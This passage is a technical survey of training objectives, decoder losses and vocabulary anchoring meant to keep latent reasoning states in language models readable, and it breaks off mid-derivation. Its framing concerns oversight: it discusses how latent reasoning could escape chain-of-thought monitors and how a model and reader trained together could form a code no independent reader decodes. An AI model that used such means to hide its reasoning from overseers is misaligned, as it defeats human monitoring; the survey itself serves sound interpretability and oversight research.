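# Training objectives that keep latent reasoning states readable

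## What are latent reasoning states, and what makes one readable?

A latent reasoning state is a vector of numbers that a language model computes partway through a problem and uses in later computation without first turning it into a word. Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the answer, and anyone can read those steps. Since late 2024, several research groups have trained models to do some or all of this work in hidden vectors instead, chiefly because a few vectors take less computation than a long written solution. A person can't read the reasoning in a list of several hundred numbers, so a smaller body of research adds terms to the loss (the quantity that training reduces) that reward vectors from which a tool can still decode the reasoning. Here, *readability loss* means any such term, and *latent* is short for latent reasoning state.

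### From words to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table inside the model gives each token $x$ an embedding $e(x)$, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text. The vector that a layer produces at a given position is a hidden state. Write $h_t$ for the hidden state of the last layer at position $t$. The output layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token:

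$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks a token from this distribution, looks up its embedding, appends it to the input and goes round again.

In explicit chain of thought, the model uses this loop as scratch paper. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) gives this example: John writes 20 pages a day; how long will he need for 3 books of 400 pages each? A model trained on written solutions produces "3\*400=1200", then "1200/20=60", then the answer, 60. Once the model has written 1200, every later step can use it as ordinary input. Later positions can also access earlier hidden states, but only from higher layers, so a result that emerges in the top layers can return to the bottom layers only as a written token.

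Whether latent states are readable matters to people who want to oversee AI systems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a standard model any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning has to pass through the text, where an automated monitor can look for signs of intended misbehaviour. They warned that models reasoning in a continuous latent space might not need to put any of their reasoning into words, and would then lose this safety advantage.

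### John's books in three latent models

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the token out of the loop. In their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. From there the last hidden state goes straight back in as the next input, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go. If $U_0$ is the embedded question and $H$ stands for running the whole stack and taking the last hidden state at the final position, then

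$$z_k = H(U_{k-1}), \qquad U_k = [\,U_{k-1},\, z_k\,], \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

Each $z_k$ is a latent. A second marker after $K$ latents returns the model to ordinary text, where it writes the answer. On John's problem, the model reads the question, computes six latents and writes 60, without writing out 1200 or the division.

Training such a model only on questions and answers does not work. On GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school word problems, GPT-2 trained this way scored 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model that answers with no reasoning. Hao and colleagues therefore used a curriculum. The model first trains on the full written solution. In the next stage, two latents replace "3\*400=1200", and the model must still write "1200/20=60" and the answer. In the stage after that, two more latents replace the division, leaving only the answer as text. The curriculum raised accuracy to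 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for explicit chain of thought.

In every stage, the loss covers only the remaining text. Hao and colleagues say explicitly that this encourages a latent to help predict what comes next, not to compress the step it replaced. In John's case, what comes next begins with 1200, so encoding that number somewhere in the latents would help. But nothing determines which of the two latents holds it or in what form, and by the last stage the written step that required it is gone.

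Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, dropped the curriculum in favour of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's internal states. Here both roles fall to the same set of weights. As teacher, the model learns to write out the solution and the answer. As student, it gets the question, computes six latents and then answers. The recurrence is Coconut's, except that each latent passes through a small two-layer network $f$ (with a normalization step) before it re-enters:

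$$z_k = H(U_{k-1}), \qquad U_k = [\,U_{k-1},\, f(z_k)\,]$$

The link between the two roles sits at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". A distillation loss measures the distance between the teacher's and the student's hidden states there, averaged over all $M$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \big|\, \mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\mathrm{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\mathrm{student}} \,\big|$$

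The operator sg, for "stop gradient", treats the teacher's state as a constant, so this term updates only the student. The total loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's text loss, the student's answer loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}$.

Shen and colleagues delete the last step of every written solution in the training data, which matters for anyone who later tries to read the latents. For John, the teacher's written steps end at "3\*400=1200", and it has to compute the 60 itself. If "1200/20=60" had stayed in, the teacher could have copied the 60, and its hidden state at the colon would have held little information worth distilling. GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8k with the last step removed, 31.7% with it kept, and 24.5% without the distillation term. Explicit chain of thought reached 44.1% in the same set-up, so CODI nearly matched it on this small model, at roughly 2.7 times the speed. The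 gap was wider on the larger Llama 3.2 1B, where CODI scored 55.6% and explicit chain of thought 61.6%.

CODI still has no loss term for any individual latent. The training signal for the first latent must propagate back from the answer, six or more positions away. Shen and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method.

A looped model puts its latents somewhere else entirely. It adds no positions between question and answer, and instead runs the same layers several times at each position before producing a word. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built such a model with 3.5 billion parameters, known as Huginn. It has an opening group of layers $P$ (the prelude), a core $R$ that repeats, and a closing group $C$ (the coda):

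$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state starts as random noise, and the embedded question $e$ re-enters on every pass; both choices stabilize the recurrence. Huginn has eight distinct layers (two before the core, four in it and two after), but with 32 passes through the core they unroll to a depth of 132. If John's question ends in "The answer is:", the latents that matter most are the successive states $s_1, \dots, s_{32}$ at that colon. The model keeps revising one state instead of producing a sequence of separate thoughts, so a person looking for the multiplication has to find the pass on which it happened.

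The Ouro models, from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, have a plainer design. They apply the entire layer stack $\mathcal{M}$ up to four times, and the output layer can produce a prediction after each loop $t$:

$$F^{(t)} = \mathrm{lmhead} \circ \underbrace{\mathcal{M} \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{M}}_{t \text{ times}} \circ \mathrm{emb}$$

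Here emb is the embedding table and lmhead is the output layer. Looped models can also reason in writing. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Ouro on written reasoning, so these versions can reason through looping and in writing at once.

### Four kinds of reader

To find out whether these vectors encode 1200, a person needs a *reader*, which is any tool that turns a latent into something they can check.

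The logit lens takes the least work of these methods and needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state that was never meant for output, computing $\mathrm{softmax}(W z_k)$ and listing the tokens with the highest scores. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's first latent, read this way, often gave intermediate quantities from the calculation. Shen and colleagues tested CODI on the problems it answered correctly. The top five tokens contained the intermediate results of the reference trace, the written solution that comes with the problem, in 97.1% of problems with one such step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. In the case they examined closely, a latent that decoded to nothing meaningful came between each result and the next. So a model trained without a readability loss can still be partly readable, though a top-five match on solved problems is a lenient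 test.

The logit lens needs adapting for looped models, because a state in the middle of the recurrence has not yet passed through the coda, the closing layers that prepare it for $W$. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) therefore uses both the logit lens and a "coda lens" on Huginn. The coda lens decodes the state with the model's coda.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict one fact from a hidden state. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the standard form, $\mathrm{softmax}(Vh + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state and training sets only $V$ and $b$. For problems like John's, a probe might learn to predict whether the first intermediate result exceeds 1,000. A probe needs labelled examples and can detect only what its designer thought to look for.

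An auxiliary decoder turns a latent state into a whole reasoning step. In *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the decoder is a second language model with the same architecture as the first. It receives a single latent $z_k$ as a prefix and learns to write the $k$-th step of the reference trace. In John's problem, it should write "3\*400=1200" from the first latent and "1200/20=60" from the second. After training, the decoder can be discarded or kept to inspect the latents.

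A verbalizer describes a hidden state in free text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one, using no reference descriptions as targets in the final training. One language model turns a hidden state $h$ into a passage of text, and a second turns the text back into a vector $\hat{h}$. The first model's reward increases as the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ decreases. They tested the method on ordinary hidden states in Claude models that reason in text, so it provides little evidence yet about whether a verbalizer can read Coconut-style latents.

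The more expressive a reader is, the more of its output may come from its own computation instead of from the latent. A linear probe can do little arithmetic, but an auxiliary decoder that finds only a 3 and a 400 in John's first latent could multiply them and write "1200". A person who saw that output would wrongly conclude that the model had already done the multiplication.

### What a readability loss changes

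Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. The probes don't affect the model's training, because a stop-gradient blocks any signal from the probe back into the model. Similarly, fitting any reader to a frozen model improves the reader but leaves the latents unchanged. If the latents hold 1200 in a form that the reader cannot extract, fitting the reader does not change that form.

A readability loss removes that block on purpose. In general form,

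$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{read}}\big(g_\phi(z_1,\dots,z_K),\, c\big)$$

where $\theta$ are the model's weights, $g_\phi$ is the reader with weights $\phi$, and $c$ is the *designated content*, the facts that the designers want to keep decodable. For John, $c$ might be the two written steps. The number $\lambda$ sets how much readability counts against getting the answer right. Training then follows two gradients:

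$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda \sum_{k} \Big(\frac{dz_k}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{read}}}{\partial z_k}, \qquad \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{read}}$$

The gradient on $\phi$ trains the reader to interpret the latents. The sum over $k$ is the part that matters, because it trains the model to produce latents the reader can interpret. A stop-gradient on the latents removes this sum, so the reader measures the latents without changing how the model produces them.

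SIM-CoT is a direct instance. Its loss is a weighted sum of the decoder's error on the written steps and the model's error on the answer, and Wei and colleagues state that gradients from the step loss pass through the decoder into the latents and on into the model. They also reach further than one latent at a time. The model computes $z_2$ from an input that includes $z_1$, so

$$\frac{dz_2}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\frac{dz_1}{d\theta}$$

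and an error in decoding "1200/20=60" from the second latent also adjusts the first. This is *step-level supervision*: each latent has a target of its own, where CODI has one target for the whole sequence. Ferreira and colleagues accordingly class SIM-CoT as strong supervision and CODI as weak. Some other methods add no reader and instead restrict what a latent may be, for instance by forcing it to stay close to a mixture of word embeddings. That too shapes the latents during training.

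Removing the block means the reader's error is no longer an independent measure of readability. When the model and reader train together, they can develop a code that no other reader can decode, and the joint reader's low error would not reveal this. Also, given the latents, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{read}}$ does not depend on the answer. A latent from which the decoder perfectly recovers "3\*400=1200" earns the full reward even if the model never uses it afterwards.

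### Four things "readable" can mean

Claims about readable latents tend to slide between four properties, and John's 1200 is enough to tell them apart.

The weakest claim is that the latent *stores* the number. This means that if the three books become four, so that the total becomes 1600, some function, however complicated, could tell the new vector from the old one. This condition is very easy to meet, because the question already determines the total and a latent that merely copies the 3 and the 400 would satisfy it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the general point by comparing a picture of a lion with the same file shown as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the picture. Similarly, layers in a network can only make information about the input easier to use, not add to it.

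A stronger property is that an independent reader, fitted after training and separate from any reader used during it, can recover the number. This is what "decodable" should mean. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested this on Coconut and CODI models trained without a readability loss. They took the top ten logit-lens tokens at each latent and searched backwards from the final answer for the numbers that each step needs. For John, the search would start at 60, look for 1200 and 20 at earlier positions, and then look for 3 and 400 before the 1200. When the model's answer was correct, they found a complete reference trace up to 65–93% of the time, depending on the model. When it was wrong, they found one less readily. Those figures are the baseline for arithmetic of this kind, and a readability loss is useful only to the extent that it improves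 on them.

Whether a *verbalizer states the content truly* is a separate question, because its sentence about a number may be false even when the vector holds that number in plain form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer's explanations usually had the right theme but often got particulars wrong. Given text about a historical dynasty, for example, it might name a king whom the text never mentions. The equivalent for John would be "a problem about writing speed, with a running total of 1,500 pages". Readers could learn from this what the model is working on, but they couldn't use it to check the model's arithmetic. The reconstruction half of the system offers only a weak check on the explanations. Deleting true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

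Finally, the model may or may not *use* the number. We can test this by replacing John's latents with those from the four-book version of the problem, where the total is 1600, and leaving the question unchanged. If the answer moves from 60 to 80, the latents are *load-bearing*. If it stays at 60, the model reached its answer by another route, most likely straight from the question, which is still in its input. Real models may do this too. On two sets of logic puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI models almost always gave the same answer when they skipped the latents altogether.

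## Can a decoder loss make each latent state spell out a reasoning step?

Wei and colleagues introduced SIM-CoT's decoder loss to fix unstable training. They wanted Coconut to reason in more steps, so they trained GPT-2 with increasing numbers of latents on GSM8k-Aug, a set of about 385,000 grade-school math problems whose written solutions consist only of equations. (Coconut uses two vectors for each reasoning step, and they count each pair as one latent, so five latents are ten vectors.) Accuracy generally rose from one latent to four. At five, training became unstable and accuracy fell to 12.5%, below the 19.1% that GPT-2 reaches without reasoning.

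### The collapse at five latents

To find out what had gone wrong, Wei and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the latents into their top eight tokens. The latents in a working model decoded to a mix of numbers and operators such as + and ×, while those in the failed model decoded mostly to numbers. For John's books, that would leave a 3 and a 400 with no operator to show whether to add or multiply them.

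The geometry of the latents had changed too. Wei and colleagues tracked the average distance between latents, and the average distance from a latent to $\mu$, the mean of all the word embeddings:

$$\mathrm{Dist} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{DistVC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \lVert z_k - \mu \rVert_2$$

In a healthy run with five latents, the distance between latents and their distance to the vocabulary centre were both 28.34. In the failed run, the distance between latents dropped to 4.21, so the vectors were nearly identical, and the distance to the vocabulary centre grew to 39.39. With SIM-CoT's step targets, the distances were 32.81 between latents and 29.80 to the vocabulary centre.

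Wei and colleagues blame the collapse on the lack of step-level supervision. The distances between the latents alone can't establish that, since they would look the same whatever the cause. Better evidence is that training became stable once each step had its own target.

### SIM-CoT's objective

SIM-CoT forms each latent $z_k$ exactly as Coconut does, with a preset number of latents $K$.

The auxiliary decoder has to write the $k$-th step, $s_k = (y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}, \dots)$, without seeing the question or the other latents. It gets only $z_k$ and the correct tokens of the step so far. With $q_\phi$ for the probabilities it assigns, the step loss adds up its errors over all tokens and all steps:

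$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}} = -\sum_{k} \log q_\phi(s_k \mid z_k), \qquad \log q_\phi(s_k \mid z_k) = \sum_{t} \log q_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid y_{k,<t},\, z_k)$$

The main model, meanwhile, has to produce the answer $a$ from the question $x$ and the latents, and the total loss weights the two errors by constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ans}} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid x,\, z_1, \dots, z_K), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ans}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}}$$

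John's first step is "3\*400=1200". The decoder has to predict "3" from $z_1$ alone, then the multiplication sign from $z_1$ and "3", then "400", and so on. The operator, which the failed model had lost, is a target like any other token, so a latent that encodes only numbers now incurs a loss. By the time the decoder reaches 1200, "3\*400=" is already in its input, so a decoder that can multiply can predict 1200 without using $z_1$. But 1200 also opens the second step, "1200/20=60", where the decoder has to predict it from $z_2$ alone. The objective therefore trains the second latent more strongly than the first to encode the product.

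The decoder's error also trains the main model, so each latent gets a training signal from its own step as well as from the answer. Wei and colleagues add the decoder to Coconut and keep Coconut's curriculum, in which one more latent replaces one more written step every three epochs. Training continues for 15 epochs after the last replacement. They then discard the decoder, so the model runs as fast as plain Coconut, and on GPT-2 its accuracy rises from 36.6% to 44.8%.

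### More latents, bigger decoders

Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to eight latents (sixteen vectors) on GSM8k-Aug and three other arithmetic datasets. Coconut became unstable as the number of latents grew, while SIM-CoT kept working and continued to outperform it. They report the best result for each setting, so the comparison gives little information about how often individual runs fail.

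Counterintuitively, decoders larger than the model lowered accuracy below what it reached with no decoder. CODI on Llama 3.2 1B scores 52.7% on GSM8k-Aug without a decoder, 56.1% with a 1B decoder, 50.4% with a 3B decoder and 50.0% with an 8B decoder. Wei and colleagues suggest that the 1B decoder and the 1B model share a representation space because they start from the same weights, whereas a larger decoder needs an extra projection to take in the latents. That's plausible, but they ran no experiment to distinguish it from other explanations, such as a strong decoder fitting the steps with less help from the latents.

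Wei and colleagues kept the decoder after training and ran it on test problems to see what the latents hold. In one problem, about a crop of 120 watermelons, the first latent decoded to 0.3 × 120 = 36, the number harvested at the start. The second decoded to 120 − 36 = 84, the number left. The third decoded to ¾ × 84 = 63, and the fourth to 84 − 63 = 21, the answer. When a problem has fewer steps than the model has latents, the spare latents repeat the answer, and the published figures leave them out. The decoded steps are far easier to read than a list of top-ten tokens. But these are selected cases in which the model was right, and Wei and colleagues don't report how often decoded steps are correct across a test set.

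### Using the reasoner as its own decoder

A separate decoder takes up memory, and it is a different model from the one whose reasoning it is supposed to report. *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* (Xuan Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Heima, an early system for vision-language models (language models that also take images). Heima condenses each stage of a written solution into a single "thinking token". It uses three decoders to read these tokens, one each for the summary of the question, the description of the image and the reasoning itself.

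Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, describe these decoders as post-hoc. If so, their errors don't shape the thinking tokens. Zhao and colleagues' own method, SELR (Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning), removes the extra models and puts the decoding into the training loss. The model forms latents as Coconut does, then performs two tasks with them. In one, it sees the question and the latents and has to give the answer. In the other, it gets an instruction to write out the reasoning encoded in the latents, and has to reproduce the reference trace $c$, or a single step $s_i$ of it:

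$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{full}} = -\frac{1}{|c|} \log p_\theta(c \mid \mathrm{prompt},\, z_{1:K}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{single}} = -\frac{1}{|s_i|} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid \mathrm{prompt},\, z_i)$$

All the losses use the same weights $\theta$. During decoding, the model can't see the question or the image. This restriction is essential because a model that could see John's question could solve the problem again and write down that solution, whatever the latents contained.

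For text problems, Zhao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, the model gets one latent per step, and the single-step loss ties each latent to its own step. They make each step twice as likely to be sampled as the one before it, so in John's problem the division is sampled twice as often as the multiplication. In the second stage, they use six latents for every problem and switch to the full-trace loss. The finished text model can write out John's two equations from its six latents together, but it has no fixed match between latents and steps, because nothing in the second stage determines which latent holds 1200.

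On Llama 3.2 1B, SELR scored 42.5% on GSM8k, compared with 30.8% for Coconut and 64.1% for a model trained to write its reasoning out. Zhao and colleagues attribute SELR's gap with written reasoning to length, since SELR has six latents and the written solutions run to more than 150 tokens. When they cut the written reasoning off after six tokens, accuracy fell to 10.3%. This control is weak because that model wasn't trained to reason in six tokens. Zhao and colleagues also leave CODI out of the comparison because, they say, it has no mechanism for decoding its latents. But SIM-CoT's decoder gives CODI one, and the combination reaches 56.1% on the same base model.

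For the vision-language version, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100,000 image questions whose written solutions all consist of a summary, a caption and reasoning. The two-stage variants keep one latent for each of these three parts throughout. Over six benchmarks, the original model averaged 62.9%, their reimplementation of Heima 60.9%, and SELR between 63.3% and 63.7%. SELR also used about 70% fewer output tokens than the original model. Training on the answer alone gave 61.5%, so the decoding loss added about two points here. On a 7B model, SELR's lead over the original shrank to 0.1 points. Scores also fell from 44.4% to as low as 36.1% on MMVet, a benchmark that includes longer written answers.

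How good are the explanations? GPT-4o rated their similarity to the reference text from 1 to 5:

| Decoded text | Heima | SELR, two-stage variants |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the question | 4.1 | 4.2–4.3 |
| Caption of the image | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Reasoning | 3.2 | 3.4 |

SELR scores higher than Heima in every row, and it uses one 3B model, while Heima's decoders are 8B each. The summary scores best, but it only paraphrases the question. The reasoning, which an overseer would most want to read, scores closer to a 3 than to a 4. The rubric defines a 3 as sharing key elements with notable discrepancies, and a 4 as closely related with small differences. Heima was slightly ahead on the reasoning when measured by ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap.

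Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o score, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the model's final answer. The average was about 0.5 when the answer was correct and about 0.25 when it was wrong, and they take the difference as a sign that the decoded text reflects genuine reasoning. But a faithful account of mistaken reasoning should agree with the mistaken answer. The low agreement on wrong answers fits at least as well with a decoder that tends to write a sensible solution regardless of what the model went on to do. In one of their examples, Tom sails from 1 to 4 pm at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6 miles per hour. The decoded steps are correct (4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30, 30 / 6 = 5), but the model answers 2.

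### CoLT and decoding one step ahead

Two 2026 papers titled *CoLT* present different methods. In Chain of Latent Tool Calls (Zhu and Sui, 2026), a small external model unpacks the hidden states of special "seed tokens" into full written steps, so the main model continues to reason in text. Chain of Latent Thoughts (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to SIM-CoT. It trains Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, to reason in three latents, with a 0.6B decoder from the same model family.

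Hu and colleagues cut each written solution into as many pieces as there are latents and add three losses to the answer loss. The forward loss has the decoder predict the text of the next piece from one latent, whereas SIM-CoT has it predict the current piece. The backward loss feeds the decoder earlier text and brings its hidden state closer to the latent. An internal loss trains a small network to predict each latent from the one before.

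The full method averaged 79.1% over eight benchmarks, compared with 74.0% for SIM-CoT on the same model. The original model averaged 75.7% when it wrote out its reasoning, which took about ten times as long. Increasing the decoder from 0.6B to 8B parameters raised the average on four of the benchmarks from 74.8% to 75.4%, whereas a larger decoder hurt in Wei and colleagues' result. Accuracy was highest with three latents and 1.4 points lower with eight.

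One part of the ablation is hard to square with the method. Hu and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the latent in the backward loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bwd}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \frac{\tilde h_k}{\lVert \tilde h_k\rVert} - \frac{\mathrm{sg}(h_k)}{\lVert \mathrm{sg}(h_k)\rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_k$ is the latent and $\tilde h_k$ is the decoder's state, which depends only on text and the decoder's weights. As written, this loss can train the decoder but can't change the main model. Yet adding it alone to the answer loss raised accuracy from 63.6% to 69.3%, compared with 68.0% for the forward loss. Either the code differs from the formula or something else in those runs produced the gain, and until we know which, we can't tell from the ablation which loss improves accuracy. The evidence for readability is also limited to two decoded examples from a mathematics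 benchmark.

### Supervising the answer, the trajectory or the step

SIM-CoT, SELR and CoLT each combine several changes, so it is hard to tell what the decoder contributes. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) tests the components separately, mostly with GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug.

They first trained the latents only on the final answer, which gave 18.3% accuracy, no better than the 18.7% of a model without latents. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern (33.8% with latents, 33.0% without), and the two scores were identical on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Hu and colleagues' much larger vision-language model seems to behave similarly. With the answer loss alone, it averaged 63.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for the original model answering directly.

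Chen and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. The first is *gradient attenuation*. They measured the size of the training signal at each latent, $\lVert \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial z_t \rVert_2$, and found it concentrated on the first latent, with little reaching the second to the sixth. The model seems to rely on the early positions and leave the rest unused. The second is *manifold drift*, in which the latents move away from the region occupied by the embeddings of written reasoning during training. Wei and colleagues had seen much the same drift in their collapsed model.

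Two remedies are possible, and Chen and colleagues tested them separately and together. *Trajectory supervision* is Coconut's curriculum, in which the latents so far must help the model to write the steps that remain. With $k$ of $T$ steps already replaced by latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{stage}\text{-}k} = -\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s_j \mid x,\, z_{\le k},\, s_{k+1}, \dots, s_{j-1})$$

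*Space supervision* trains each latent state to represent its own reasoning step. It can use a decoder, as in SIM-CoT, or minimize the squared distance between the latent state and the average embedding of the words in the step.

Their argument for the decoder comes from information theory. The mutual information between a latent and its step measures how much knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about the step:

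$$I(z_k; s_k) = H(s_k) - H(s_k \mid z_k)$$

The first entropy depends only on the dataset, so raising the mutual information means lowering the second. No one can compute $H(s_k \mid z_k)$ directly, but the average error of any decoder $q$ gives an upper bound on it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(s_k \mid z_k)\big] \;=\; H(s_k \mid z_k) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big] \;\ge\; H(s_k \mid z_k)$$

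The extra term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the gap between the decoder's predictions and the true distribution $p$ of steps given the latent, and it is never negative. The left-hand side is SIM-CoT's step loss, up to a constant factor. Reducing this loss therefore raises a guaranteed minimum on the information the latent carries about its step. Reducing the squared distance to an average embedding gives no such guarantee. Averaging also destroys word order, so "1200/20=60" and "60/20=1200" have the same target. To test how much this matters, Chen and colleagues gave a model the perfect averages for every step, including the last one, which states the answer. It got only 41.2% of the problems right.

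To measure what the latents held after training, the researchers froze each model and trained a new decoder on the latents from all the models. This decoder is an independent reader because it did not shape the latents. The table gives accuracy and the error of one such reader, a small Transformer. Lower error means more readable latents.

| Training signal | Tie between latent and step | Accuracy | Reader's error |
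|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | none | 18.3% | 0.824 |
| Answer only | average embedding | 13.1% | 1.049 |
| Answer only | decoder | 18.2% | 0.775 |
| Trajectory | none | 31.2% | 0.722 |
| Trajectory | average embedding | 23.2% | 1.097 |
| Trajectory | decoder | 34.9% | 0.375 |

The last row is the best evidence so far that a decoder loss makes latent states readable. A model and decoder that train together could develop a code that only they can read, but here a new reader recovered the steps with about half the error it had on latents trained with the curriculum alone. The absolute errors mean little because they depend on the reader. A different reader, a two-layer network, had an error of 1.310 on the same latents. But the ranking of the six models was the same for every reader that Chen and colleagues tried. In all the models, steps became harder to recover along the chain, and those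 closest to the answer were the hardest.

The gain in accuracy is smaller than the gain in readability. With one vector per step, adding the decoder to the curriculum raised accuracy by 3.7 points. Chen and colleagues report 39.1% with two vectors per step, against 43.1% for written reasoning, but they give no curriculum-only run with two vectors, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the decoder. The results also don't quite support their claim that the information retained in the latents strictly bounds accuracy. The model with trajectory supervision and average embeddings had the least readable latents of the six but still beat all three answer-only models by at least 4.9 points.

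The third row is evidence that a decoder loss may not be enough by itself. Without the curriculum, adding the decoder did not change accuracy and made the latents only slightly easier to read. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model stores just enough in each latent to keep the decoder loss low, while the rest of the network bypasses the later latents when computing the answer. If this fully explained the result, though, the new reader should have found the stored steps, and it mostly didn't.

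SELR provides a partial, independent test of Chen and colleagues' finding that a decoder loss needs Coconut's curriculum to improve accuracy, because SELR's training never requires the latents to help with the remaining written steps. In its single-stage form, the decoding loss raised GSM8k accuracy only from 34.0% to 35.0%, much as their finding would predict. But in the two-stage form, including the single-step loss in the first stage raised accuracy from 38.0% to 42.5%. So on a larger model, a decoder loss that ties each latent to its own step can improve accuracy without the curriculum. Chen and colleagues' finding may hold only for GPT-2, the one model on which they tested the decoder loss.

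## Does tying latent states to the vocabulary keep them readable?

Instead of teaching a decoder to read an unrestricted vector, a designer can restrict the vector itself, so that a latent has to be a blend of words the model already has. This is the simplest form of *vocabulary anchoring*. With $e_v$ for the embedding of word $v$, a latent becomes a weighted average:

$$z = \sum_{v} p_v e_v, \qquad p_v \ge 0, \qquad \sum_v p_v = 1$$

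If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, $z$ is the embedding of an ordinary word. Otherwise, it is a point between word embeddings. All the possible points form the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest region without dents that contains every word's embedding.

Soft thinking, a method from 2025, builds such mixtures in an existing model without any training. At each step, it keeps the few most probable next words, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and feeds back the average of their embeddings weighted by these probabilities. Suppose a model working on the problem about John's books has reached "3\*400=" and gives 1200 a probability of 0.9 and 1600 a probability of 0.1. Ordinary decoding would most likely pick 1200, while soft thinking feeds in $0.9\,e(1200) + 0.1\,e(1600)$.

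Whoever runs the model can save the mixture weights, so no separate tool is needed to decode them. Information from the top layers can return to the bottom layers only through the mixture, as it would through a written word, so the mixture keeps part of the safety advantage that Korbak and colleagues saw in written reasoning.

*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) compared soft thinking with written reasoning on Llama models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Soft thinking did better only on the largest model. Over four sets of word problems, it averaged 26.4% against 29.9% for written reasoning with 1 billion parameters, 44.5% against 50.5% with 3 billion, and 66.0% against 61.7% with 8 billion.

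### One vector, two readings

The weights determine the vector, but the vector does not always determine the weights. Take a toy model with four words and two-dimensional embeddings:

$$e(1200) = (1,0), \quad e(1600) = (-1,0), \quad e(\times) = (0,1), \quad e(\div) = (0,-1)$$

$$\tfrac12 e(1200) + \tfrac12 e(1600) \;=\; (0,0) \;=\; \tfrac12 e(\times) + \tfrac12 e(\div)$$

The same vector, $(0,0)$, stands for both a choice between two numbers and a choice between two operations. Saved weights would show which words went into it, but the next step receives only the vector, so it computes the same thing in both cases. The saved weights can therefore record a distinction that the model has already lost.

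With a real vocabulary, far more combinations of weights can produce the same vector. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. Recovering the weights from a vector means solving 769 equations (one for each dimension and one for the sum of the weights) with 50,257 unknowns. When every token has some weight, the weights can vary in at least 49,488 independent directions without changing the vector or their sum.

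The logit lens doesn't solve the problem. In the toy model, a mixture with weight 0.9 on 1200 and 0.1 on 1600 is the vector $(0.8, 0)$. If the output layer uses the same four embeddings, the lens gives 1200 a probability of 48%, each operation 21%, and 1600 10%. It correctly ranks 1200 first, but it ranks 1600 below both operations, which aren't in the mixture.

Sparse mixtures can avoid the ambiguity. Suppose a latent may mix at most $s$ words, and two different mixtures give the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves coefficients $c_v$, not all zero, on at most $2s$ words, with

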